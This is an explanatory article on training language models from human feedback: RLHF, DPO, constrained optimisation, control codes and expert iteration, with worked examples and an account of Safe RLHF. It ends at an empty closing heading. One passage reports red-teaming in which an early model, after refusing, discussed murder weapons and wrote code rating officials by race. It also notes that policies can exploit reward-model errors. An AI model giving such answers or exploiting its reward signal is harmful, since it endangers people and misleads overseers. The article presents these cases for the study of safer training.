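# Constraints, control codes and expert iteration: three other ways to use human feedback in training language models

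## How human judgments enter training, and the alternatives named in 2022

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing. They then train it on people's judgments of its output so that it answers questions and follows instructions instead of just continuing the text it receives. This second stage is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labellers compare responses, a separate reward model learns to predict which response they will prefer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores higher.

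The recipe became standard after Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it at OpenAI to turn the language model GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Near the end of the paper, they named some other uses for the same judgments. A developer could maximise the reward while keeping harmful output under a limit, use a control code to tell the model what kind of text to produce, or train the model to imitate its own best outputs, which is called expert iteration.

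### The standard recipe

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that is mostly from the internet. The resulting base model continues a prompt in the style of internet text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages of training, answers in two sentences and stops.

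Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training to reproduce example responses. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations of good answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 passes through a set of about 13,000 prompts. The model's fit to held-out demonstrations began to worsen after the first pass, but people's ratings of its responses kept improving. This was an early sign that matching human text and earning high ratings from people are separate goals.

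Judging responses is quicker than writing them, so the next stage uses comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine responses, and a ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and to save money the researchers collected only one labeller's judgment for most comparisons, so every method that uses such data learns from noisy labels.

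A reward model turns the comparisons into a score $r_\theta(x,y)$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. It rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons in which the probability that a labeller prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right],$$

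where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. Since only differences enter, adding a constant to all the scores changes nothing; nor does adding a different constant for each prompt. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero by convention, at the average score of the labellers' demonstrations. A score from such a model therefore ranks responses to one prompt, but it cannot by itself tell a developer that a response is good enough, or safe enough. Nor do the rankings transfer perfectly between people. When the researchers left a fifth of the labellers out of training, the reward models predicted the choices of those labellers 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the labellers whose data they had used.

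Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy, which is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

with responses $y$ drawn from the policy $\pi$ itself, and with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the reference model, standing for the model as it was before this stage (for InstructGPT, the SFT model). On average the second term equals $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models, a measure of how far apart their output distributions lie, hence the name KL penalty. A large $\beta$ holds the policy near its starting point. The algorithm that OpenAI used, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples a response, compares its reward with the reward that another network (the value function) had predicted,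 and makes the response more or less likely accordingly, clipping each update so that one batch cannot move the policy far.

The KL penalty is included because the reward model only approximates human judgment. If training pushes the reward model's score too high, responses get worse by human judgment even as the score keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, treats this as the main reason for the penalty.

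The recipe worked very well by the measure Ouyang and colleagues cared about most, labellers' preferences. Labellers preferred the output of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the full-sized GPT-3. RLHF alone lowered scores on several public benchmarks, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary next-token training on pretraining data into the PPO updates.

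Later algorithms simplified the machinery. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives each an advantage $A_i = (r_i - \bar r)/s$, where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards; responses that beat their siblings become more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in 2023, drops the separate reward model as well and applies a supervised loss to the preference pairs:

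$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with the policy's log-ratio to the reference model in place of the reward. According to Lambert, DPO solves the same optimisation problem as RLHF with fewer components.

### What Ouyang and colleagues proposed

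When aims conflict, a single preference score has to favour one over another, and InstructGPT's makers were not happy with how they handled the main conflict. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, labellers producing training data put helpfulness first, but labellers grading the finished models put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the researchers really cared about. The finished models mostly followed instructions, and when instructed to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

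Section 5.4 of the paper, which discusses open questions about reducing harm and about control more generally, mentions each of the three methods in one sentence. The paper reports no experiments on any of them. Control codes appear in a paragraph on steering, where Ouyang and colleagues call "combining RLHF with other methods of steerability" a promising path, so they meant the codes as an addition to RLHF. The next paragraph, on replacing the training algorithm, mentions expert iteration and "simpler behavior cloning methods that use a subset of the comparison data". It also mentions constrained optimisation, which would maximise the reward model's score "conditioned on generating a small number of harmful behaviors". "Conditioned on" here means "subject to", and of the three methods only control codes involve conditioning the model in the probabilistic sense.

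OpenAI was more familiar with these ideas than the paper suggests. Its announcement *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), published in late January, about five weeks before the paper, lists safety-specific control tokens among the ideas its researchers were already exploring. According to a footnote, the InstructGPT models sold to customers came from "a similar but slightly different training method". OpenAI later described that method in an index of its models, which *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) summarises. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with a method it called FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. It used PPO against a reward model only for the successor, text-davinci-003, released in November 2022. *How Much Better is OpenAI’s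 Newest GPT-3 Model?*, by Scale AI, which helped to supply the human feedback, also reports the use of PPO.

So a simple relative of expert iteration was probably in commercial use while the paper listed expert iteration as something to explore, and few outsiders noticed. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the writer corrects an earlier post that had attributed the narrow, repetitive output of text-davinci-002 to RLHF. But FeedME is not a clean test of imitation without reinforcement learning. A commenter under the post relayed an answer from Jan Leike, one of the two leaders of the InstructGPT team, that the top-rated samples came from "a mix of previously trained models". Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of those models had been trained with RLHF.

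### A limit, a label or a filter

Constrained optimisation turns judgments of harm into a limit. The developer trains a cost model on these judgments, giving each response a cost $c(x,y)$, and looks for the policy that maximises $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$ subject to $\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$, where $d$ is the most harm the developer will tolerate on average. This differs from subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward, which would let a sufficiently helpful response outweigh its harm. Setting a limit requires labellers to judge harm separately from quality. It also requires a meaningful zero, which a score fitted to comparisons alone does not have. Well-chosen yes-or-no questions can supply one. Ouyang and colleagues first asked labellers whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the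 text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrates a protected class or contains violent content. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, applied the constrained approach to language models with separate human labels for helpfulness and harm.

With control codes, each training text carries a marker $f$ for how people judged it. Training minimises $-\log \pi(y \mid f, x)$, the ordinary next-token loss with the marker as part of the context. When the model is used, the developer supplies the marker for good text. Training and generating this way is called conditional training. The term "control code" comes from CTRL, a 2019 language model whose codes named things like the source and style of a text. Bad examples can stay in the training set and remain useful, because the model has to learn what distinguishes them from good ones. A marker can also record whose judgment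 it was. Elsewhere in their paper, Ouyang and colleagues suggest models that could be conditioned on the preferences of particular groups, because no single model can satisfy people who disagree. They add that somebody would still have to decide which groups count.

Expert iteration uses judgments to filter the model's responses. The model generates several responses to each prompt, a judge selects the best, and fine-tuning minimises $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the selected responses only. The improved model then generates new responses, and the process repeats. The name dates from work on game-playing programs in 2017. A single round is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and choosing the best of $n$ samples at the time of use, without training, is called best-of-$n$. The cloning that Ouyang and colleagues mention is simpler still, because it uses responses that already exist. *SuperHF*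 (2023) includes an example, a model fine-tuned on the chosen response from each of 49,516 preference pairs. The weakness of filtering is that the model never trains on the rejected responses. *Bridging the Gap* objects that responses without positive feedback may also hold useful information.

These uses overlap with one another and with reinforcement learning. Developers usually enforce a limit by reinforcement learning, running PPO on $r - \lambda c$ and adjusting the weight $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, as they go: up while the average cost exceeds $d$, down while it does not. The link between filters and reinforcement learning is closer than it looks. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, follows the gradient

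$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[h(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y\mid x)\right],$$

where $h$ is the feedback. Let $h$ be 1 for a response that passes the filter and 0 for one that fails. The failures drop out of the sum, and what remains is exactly the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the responses that passed. The match holds only as long as the samples come from the current policy, whereas expert iteration typically takes many steps on one batch before sampling afresh. Still, it explains why Lambert can file rejection sampling under RLHF, as its "most basic" technique.

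In practice, developers combine these methods. According to *Bridging the Gap*, Google's dialogue model LaMDA learned both to produce responses that crowd-workers had rated highly and to predict the ratings, then used those predictions to discard any candidate response whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, many of them the model's own filtered samples, and then applied reinforcement learning again.

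### Where the judgments come from

The term "human feedback" covers several kinds of judge, and a result obtained with one kind may not hold for another. In the strict sense, the judges are people. They are slow and expensive, and their judgments reflect their own preferences. Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of their labellers, who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and to their own preferences, because they wrote the labelling instructions.

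Models trained on people's labels, such as reward models and toxicity classifiers, usually stand in for human judges. The InstructGPT team, for example, used the Perspective classifier alongside human raters to measure toxic output. Such models can judge millions of responses cheaply enough to make reinforcement learning and repeated filtering practical, but they also make errors that the policy can learn to exploit.

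Another language model can judge the outputs by following written principles. People supply the principles but make few or none of the individual judgments, so the human contribution is about a page of instructions, plus whatever the judging model absorbed in its own training. *Bridging the Gap* cites a 2022 finding by Bai and colleagues that this kind of feedback made a model more harmless without making it less helpful.

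Rule-based checkers involve no opinion. They compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run code against tests. Training on such signals is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards; Tülu 3 used it on roughly 10,000 prompts and R1 on a far larger scale. A checker can be wrong or incomplete, but it does not drift away from human taste as a reward model can, because it does not model taste. Success with expert iteration on mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work when answers are judged for tact or harm.

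## The output distribution each use of feedback aims at

If training worked perfectly, with unlimited samples and a network that could represent any distribution, each use of feedback would turn the reference model into a particular new distribution over responses, given by a short formula. This formula describes the distribution a developer aims for by choosing that method, regardless of how well the training goes.

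For a given prompt, let $p_0(y)$ be the probability that the reference model gives the response $y$. Every formula below multiplies $p_0(y)$ by a factor that depends on the judgments, then divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to one. A response that the reference model would never give therefore keeps a probability of zero, however good it is.

A prompt with only four possible answers is enough to compare the target distributions. Answer D has the highest reward and is the only harmful one. It might be a thorough reply that includes dangerous instructions. The last row gives the probability that a judge, asked for one overall verdict, calls each answer good.

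| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference probability $p_0$ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Reward $r$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cost $c$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| P(good) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

### Reward with a KL penalty

RLHF maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_0)$. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

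Solving the definition for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_0) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

In the example with $\beta = 1$, the four products $p_0 e^r$ are 0.40, 0.82, 1.48 and 2.01. Dividing by their sum, 4.70, gives D a probability of 43%, up from 10%. The average reward rises from 1.0 to 2.08. Halving $\beta$ raises D's probability to 75%, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, that probability approaches 100%.

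Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from the case with no KL penalty, where the best policy gives only the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They argue that penalizing distance from the reference model changes the problem into one of updating beliefs, rather than just patching it. The reference model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior.

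Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), makes the evidence explicit in its derivation. It shifts the rewards so that none is above zero. Then $e^{r/\beta}$ lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as the probability of the event "this response is optimal". In the example, these probabilities are 0.05, 0.14, 0.37 and 1. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of responses conditional on that event is $\pi^*$. Reinforcement learning then amounts to variational inference, which searches the distributions that the network can represent for the one closest to the posterior. The mathematics is older than its use on language models. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and traces it to earlier work on control as inference.

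This view usefully separates two mistakes a developer can make, specifying the wrong target and approximating the right one badly. Korbak and colleagues go further and doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework. They note that reward maximisation without a divergence term degenerates, whereas other methods that minimise divergence from a target work well without being equivalent to reinforcement learning.

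The equivalence is a theorem, but this further conclusion is an interpretation, since the algebra works equally well in both directions. The "evidence" is also partly stipulated, because nobody observes the event "optimal" and its probability depends on a $\beta$ that the developer picks. The paper concedes that the Bayesian view offers little help in choosing such settings. The view also doesn't explain why, in experiments by Bai and colleagues, reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

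### A limit on expected cost

Now add the requirement that the expected cost be at most $d$, and keep the KL penalty. For a fixed multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, consider

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_0) - \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] - d\right).$$

This is the previous problem with $r - \lambda c$ in place of $r$, plus a constant, so its optimum is

$$\pi_\lambda(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{(r(y)-\lambda c(y))/\beta}.$$

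Raising $\lambda$ lowers the expected cost. If the reward target already respects the limit, $\lambda$ is zero. Otherwise, the right $\lambda$ is the one at which the expected cost equals $d$. No policy within the limit then has a higher original objective than $\pi_\lambda$. For any such policy, the added term is zero or positive, so its original objective is no higher than the expression above. $\pi_\lambda$ maximises that expression, and its own added term is zero, so its original objective equals the maximum.

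With a 5% limit on harm in the example, the harmless answers have a combined weight of 2.69, so D's weight has to fall from 2.01 to 0.142. That requires $e^{-\lambda} = 0.0706$, or $\lambda \approx 2.65$. The new probabilities are 14.1%, 28.8%, 52.1% and 5%, and the average reward drops from 2.08 to 1.48. The ratios among A, B and C are the same as under the reward alone, because the multiplier changes only the harmful answer's weight.

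A limit and a fixed penalty behave differently when the rewards change. Suppose the reward model's score for D rises from 3 to 5. With the penalty fixed at 2.65, D's share would rise from 5% to 28%. With a 5% limit, the multiplier would rise to 4.65 and D's share would stay at 5%. In a real system, the limit usually applies to the average over all prompts, with one $\lambda$ for all of them, so some prompts can exceed 5% as long as others fall below it.

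Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, consider the case without a reward, where the developer wants whichever distribution within the limit is closest to the reference model. The factor is then $e^{-\lambda c}$ alone. With a 5% limit in the example, the probability of D falls to 5% and the probabilities of the harmless answers all rise in the same proportion, to 42.2%, 31.7% and 21.1%. They call this a projection of the model onto the set of safe distributions.

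When the limit is zero, the multiplier grows without bound, D disappears, and the target becomes the reward target conditioned on the answer being harmless. Korbak and colleagues describe a similar target for a dialogue system that must never curse. Texts containing a curse get a factor of 0 and all others get a factor of 1, so the relative odds of the others don't change.

### Conditioning on "good", and filtering for it

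A control code asks for responses that carry the label "good". Bayes' rule gives their distribution directly:

$$p(y \mid \text{good}) = \frac{p_0(y)\,P(\text{good}\mid y)}{\sum_{y'} p_0(y')\,P(\text{good}\mid y')}.$$

The products in the example are 0.04, 0.15, 0.18 and 0.03. Dividing each by their sum, 0.40, gives a target of 10%, 37.5%, 45% and 7.5%. Judges actually supply the label, unlike the invented event "optimal", and P(good) is how often they supply it.

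In one round of expert iteration, the reference model generates a response $y$ with probability $p_0(y)$ and the judge accepts it with probability $P(\text{good}\mid y)$, so its share of the accepted responses is the same fraction as before. Fine-tuning a model to imitate an unlimited supply of accepted responses reproduces that distribution. One round therefore has the same target as conditional training, provided that both start from the same $p_0$.

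That condition often isn't met. When a developer adds control codes during pretraining, $p_0$ is the distribution of the training text, mostly written by people. In expert iteration, it is the distribution of the model's own output. The two methods also need the same judge, and the filter has to keep an answer whenever the judge calls it good. A developer who instead keeps every answer whose P(good) is above 0.4 gets a different target, in which B has 60%, C has 40% and the other answers have 0%.

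If the developer repeats the filtering, the second round starts from the output of the first, and the factor applies again. After $k$ rounds the target is

$$p_k(y) \propto p_0(y)\,P(\text{good}\mid y)^k.$$

This is the distribution of responses that $k$ independent judges would all approve. The table sets two rounds beside the other targets.

| Target | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
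| Reference model | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Reward with KL penalty, $\beta = 1$ | 8.5% | 17.3% | 31.4% | 42.7% |
| The same, with harm limited to 5% | 14.1% | 28.8% | 52.1% | 5% |
| Conditioning on "good", or one round of filtering | 10% | 37.5% | 45% | 7.5% |
| Two rounds of filtering | 1.6% | 30% | 64.8% | 3.6% |

Iteration concentrates probability on fewer answers, which reduces variety. Two answers drawn independently from the reference model differ 70% of the time. That figure falls to 64% after one round, 49% after two and 35% after three, when C has 78% of the probability.

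The sharpening depends on graded judgments. If a checker accepts every correct answer and rejects every incorrect one, each factor is 1 or 0, and squaring it changes nothing. Further rounds can still help in practice by finding correct answers to prompts the model had not yet answered correctly, but they do not change the ideal target distribution.

As for harm, filtering reduced D from 10% to 7.5% and then to 3.6%. These percentages resulted from a verdict that combines quality and harm, so nobody chose them directly, and they would have been different if the judge had valued D's thoroughness slightly more. A developer could label harm separately and condition on its absence, but that aims for zero. Only the constraint lets the developer set a level in between and maintains it when the rewards change.

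### How repeated selection relates to RLHF

Filtering also aims at the solution to a KL-penalised problem. If the reward is $\log P(\text{good}\mid y)$, the RLHF formula gives the one-round target when $\beta = 1$ and the target after $k$ rounds when $\beta = 1/k$. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version, which covers any rule that is more likely to accept a sample the higher its reward or its rank within the batch. The accepted samples follow the optimum of a KL-penalised problem whose reward is, up to scale, the logarithm of the probability of acceptance. The paper is about image and molecule generators, but the lemma does not depend on what the samples are.

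Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, reach a similar result by modelling how people use image generators. A user sees $K$ candidates and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options. The next model trains on the picks. In the limit of large $K$, one round multiplies the distribution by $e^r$, so $t$ rounds have the same target as RLHF with $\beta = 1/t$. In the four-answer example, two such rounds would take D to 75%, as halving $\beta$ does. The effect is milder with few candidates, because one round cannot multiply a response's probability by more than $K$.

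They also prove that the average of $e^r$ rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, that the variance shrinks to zero, and that the model converges to the reference distribution restricted to the responses with the highest reward. Mixing a fixed share of reference data into each round prevents this collapse, because each response then keeps at least that share of its original probability. *SIFR* (2026) reports that repeated fine-tuning on reward-weighted samples fails in practice for flow models, a class of generators, partly because of this collapse.

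### Why exact sampling is wasteful

The event "optimal" also yields a way to draw from $\pi^*$ without training anything. Let $r_{\max}$ be any upper bound on the reward. Draw $y$ from the reference model and accept it with probability

$$\exp\left(\frac{r(y)-r_{\max}}{\beta}\right).$$

The accepted responses are exact samples from $\pi^*$, by the classical rejection-sampling lemma. The proof is the filtering argument with this expression in place of P(good). The factor $e^{-r_{\max}/\beta}$ is the same for every response, so it cancels.

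This procedure throws away many draws. The share it accepts is the average of the expression over the reference model, which is 23% in the example, or about four draws for each response kept. Lowering $\beta$ brings the share down towards 10%, the reference probability of the top answer, D. If the best response to a real prompt has a probability of one in a million, a small $\beta$ means something like a million draws for each response kept. The true maximum is also unknown, and a cautious bound lowers the share further. With $r_{\max} = 10$ instead of 3, the procedure would accept about one draw in 4,700. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that the ratio between the two distributions often grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

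Developers therefore usually settle for best-of-$n$, which many papers also call rejection sampling. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, follow the lemma more closely. They draw 64 candidates per prompt, use them to estimate the acceptance probabilities, and build preference pairs from the accepted responses. They describe keeping only the top scorers as the limit of the procedure as $\beta$ approaches zero, which means trusting the reward model completely. They advise a larger $\beta$ when the reward model is less reliable.

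### What the formulas leave out

Real training uses a finite number of samples. A response with a reference probability of one in a thousand has a 90% chance of not appearing among 100 draws. If it doesn't appear, filtering cannot raise its probability, whereas the formulas would multiply that probability by the full factor.

Training also stops before it reaches the target. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, study a policy that takes $S$ gradient steps on each batch of reward-weighted samples before drawing a new one. The target in each round is the current policy multiplied by the reward, but the policy may not reach it in $S$ steps. For a simple choice among $K$ actions with known average rewards, they prove that the policy still converges to the best action, as Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression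 Converges to a Global Optimum*, had proved for exact fitting in each round. But if the best action starts with a small probability $x$, resampling after every step can leave the policy stuck on worse actions for a time of order $x^{-(K-1)}$. Taking about $1/x$ steps per batch avoids this delay.

RLHF has a similar gap. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance, and a policy whose training stops early need not be any posterior. Korbak likewise says that RLHF implements conditioning "in the limit", and distinguishes this from the stronger claim that models trained with RLHF in practice are best seen as conditional models.

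If the network cannot represent the target, methods that share that target can still learn different distributions. Imitation and conditional training minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target}\,\|\,\pi)$, which heavily penalises a model for missing any response that the target contains. Reinforcement learning minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{target})$, which penalises a model for producing responses that are rare under the target, so the model can lose some good responses without a large penalty.

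The scores may be wrong, and the formulas carry their errors into the target distribution. If a reward model overrates a response by $\delta$, the target multiplies that response's odds against any correctly scored response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. For an error of 1, that factor is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$. Filtering also multiplies errors, once per round. If the judge calls D good 60% of the time when the right figure is 30%, D's odds against the other answers are twice what they should be after one round and four times after two. Such errors are common. The reward model that Liu and colleagues trained on human preferences picked the response that people preferred 73% of the time on summaries and 70% on assistant dialogues. In image experiments by Ferbach and colleagues, which used a classifier's confidence in place of human taste, repeated curation amplified the classifier's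 biases.

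## The case for constraints: harm as a limit, not a price

In the four-answer example, a fixed penalty let the harmful answer's share grow when its reward rose, while a limit held it steady. A single blended score behaves like the fixed penalty. It weighs harm against helpfulness, and at any finite weight, a sufficiently helpful response can make up for any amount of harm. Advocates of constraints object that some harms should be ruled out however helpful the response is. For example, being clear and complete doesn't make instructions for building a weapon acceptable and, if anything, makes them worse.

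They also object that nobody knows the right weight on harm in advance, because it depends on the scales of both scores and on the mix of prompts. A developer has to pick a weight, train a model, see how harmful it is, and try again. With a limit, the developer can state the acceptable level of harm before training, then check whether the model meets it by sampling responses and measuring their harm.

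### Constrained decision problems

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. An agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward $R$ and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. Each policy $\pi$ has an expected return $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t]$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. A constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, adds cost functions $C_1, \dots, C_m$ and limits $d_1, \dots, d_m$. The task becomes

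$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i \;\text{ for every } i,$$

where $J_{C_i}(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total of the $i$-th cost. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward and cost usually arrive with the last token.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, made this framework practical for neural networks. Their algorithm, CPO, looks at each update for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that meet two conditions. The policy's estimated cost has to be within the limit, and its average KL divergence from the current policy can be at most $\delta$. Because the policy moves only a short way, data gathered with the old policy gives a fair estimate of the new one's cost. They prove that the true cost after an update is at most

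$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected cost. The guarantee is loose on long tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, it allows an excess of about 1,400 times $\epsilon$.

The experiments were more encouraging than the bound. In some tasks, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but incurred a cost for leaving a safe zone narrower than the circle. In others, they earned reward for collecting apples under a constraint to avoid bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in every task. Fixed penalty weights were very hard to choose. A four-legged robot incurred enormous costs in pursuit of reward when the weight was 1, but when the weight was 5 it kept its costs low and never learned to earn any reward.

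Achiam and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which carries a multiplier $\lambda$ from one update to the next:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. Training with this method usually ended within the limit but often exceeded it along the way. In one run, the four-legged robot stayed within the limit for about 350 iterations, then learned to run, and its costs jumped faster than the multiplier could rise. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could greatly reduce the reward. Researchers who applied constraints to language models used a version of this simpler rule, without CPO's guarantee for each update.

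### Safe RLHF, step by step

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) describe their method as the first to combine constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF. The human feedback came from 70 crowdworkers, selected by a test from about 200 candidates. They first marked each response as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. They then compared pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

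Separating the questions made the labels somewhat more consistent. Workers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. The researchers' approval rate in spot checks was at least 90% with separate questions and below 80% with the single one. Some workers struggled to understand the separation, though, and the researchers wrote two guides to explain it.

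The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model. The harm labels train a cost model $c$, whose loss has two parts. For a pair in which labellers judged $y_h$ more harmful than $y_s$, let $s$ be $+1$ for a response they marked unsafe and $-1$ for one they marked safe. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_h)-c(x,y_s)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_h\,c(x,y_h)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_s\,c(x,y_s)\big)\big].$$

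The first part is the Bradley-Terry loss again, which trains the model to tell which response is worse. The second part trains it to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. An unsafe response with a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to this part of the loss, while the same response with a cost of $-2$ adds 2.13, so training pushes unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below. This has the same effect as comparing every response with an imaginary borderline response whose cost is zero. Zero therefore marks the boundary between safe and unsafe, whereas it has no particular meaning in a score fitted only to comparisons.

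Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. They set the limit $d$ to 0 in the first round of training and to $-3$ in the second and third.

Training alternates between the policy and the multiplier. The policy takes a PPO step that raises $(r - \lambda c)/(1+\lambda)$, with the usual KL penalty. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ stops the steps from growing with the multiplier. The multiplier then changes according to

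$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar c - d),$$

where $\bar c$ is a moving average of the cost model's recent scores. The third round started with $\lambda = 1$ and used $\alpha = 0.04$ and $d = -3$. Suppose that the average cost is 2, then 0, then $-5$. The updates would be as follows.

| Average cost $\bar c$ | Excess over the limit | $\lambda$ before | $\lambda$ after | Weight on cost after, $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ |
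| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 0 | 3 | 1.22 | 1.41 | 59% |
| −5 | −2 | 1.41 | 1.26 | 56% |

In the second row, the multiplier rises even though the cost is falling, because the policy is still over the limit. Working with the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive, but it also makes the adjustment proportional to $\lambda$, so a small multiplier recovers slowly. An excess of 5 raises $\lambda$ by 22% when $\lambda = 1$, but by only 0.2% when $\lambda = 0.01$. If a model had been safe for a long time and then learned something harmful, its multiplier could grow too slowly to keep up, as happened with the four-legged robot.

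Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples. In each round, the current model produced three to six different responses to each prompt, which gave 3 to 15 pairs to label. They trained new reward and cost models on the labels, then trained the policy.

Before the second and third rounds, they also attacked the latest model, a practice called red-teaming, and added the prompts that exposed its weaknesses. The first-round model, for example, refused to name the ideal murder weapon but then discussed knives and guns. It also wrote a short program that rated government officials by race, although it gave no harmful answer when the researchers asked for such a judgment directly. The third-round model refused both requests.

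### What Safe RLHF achieved

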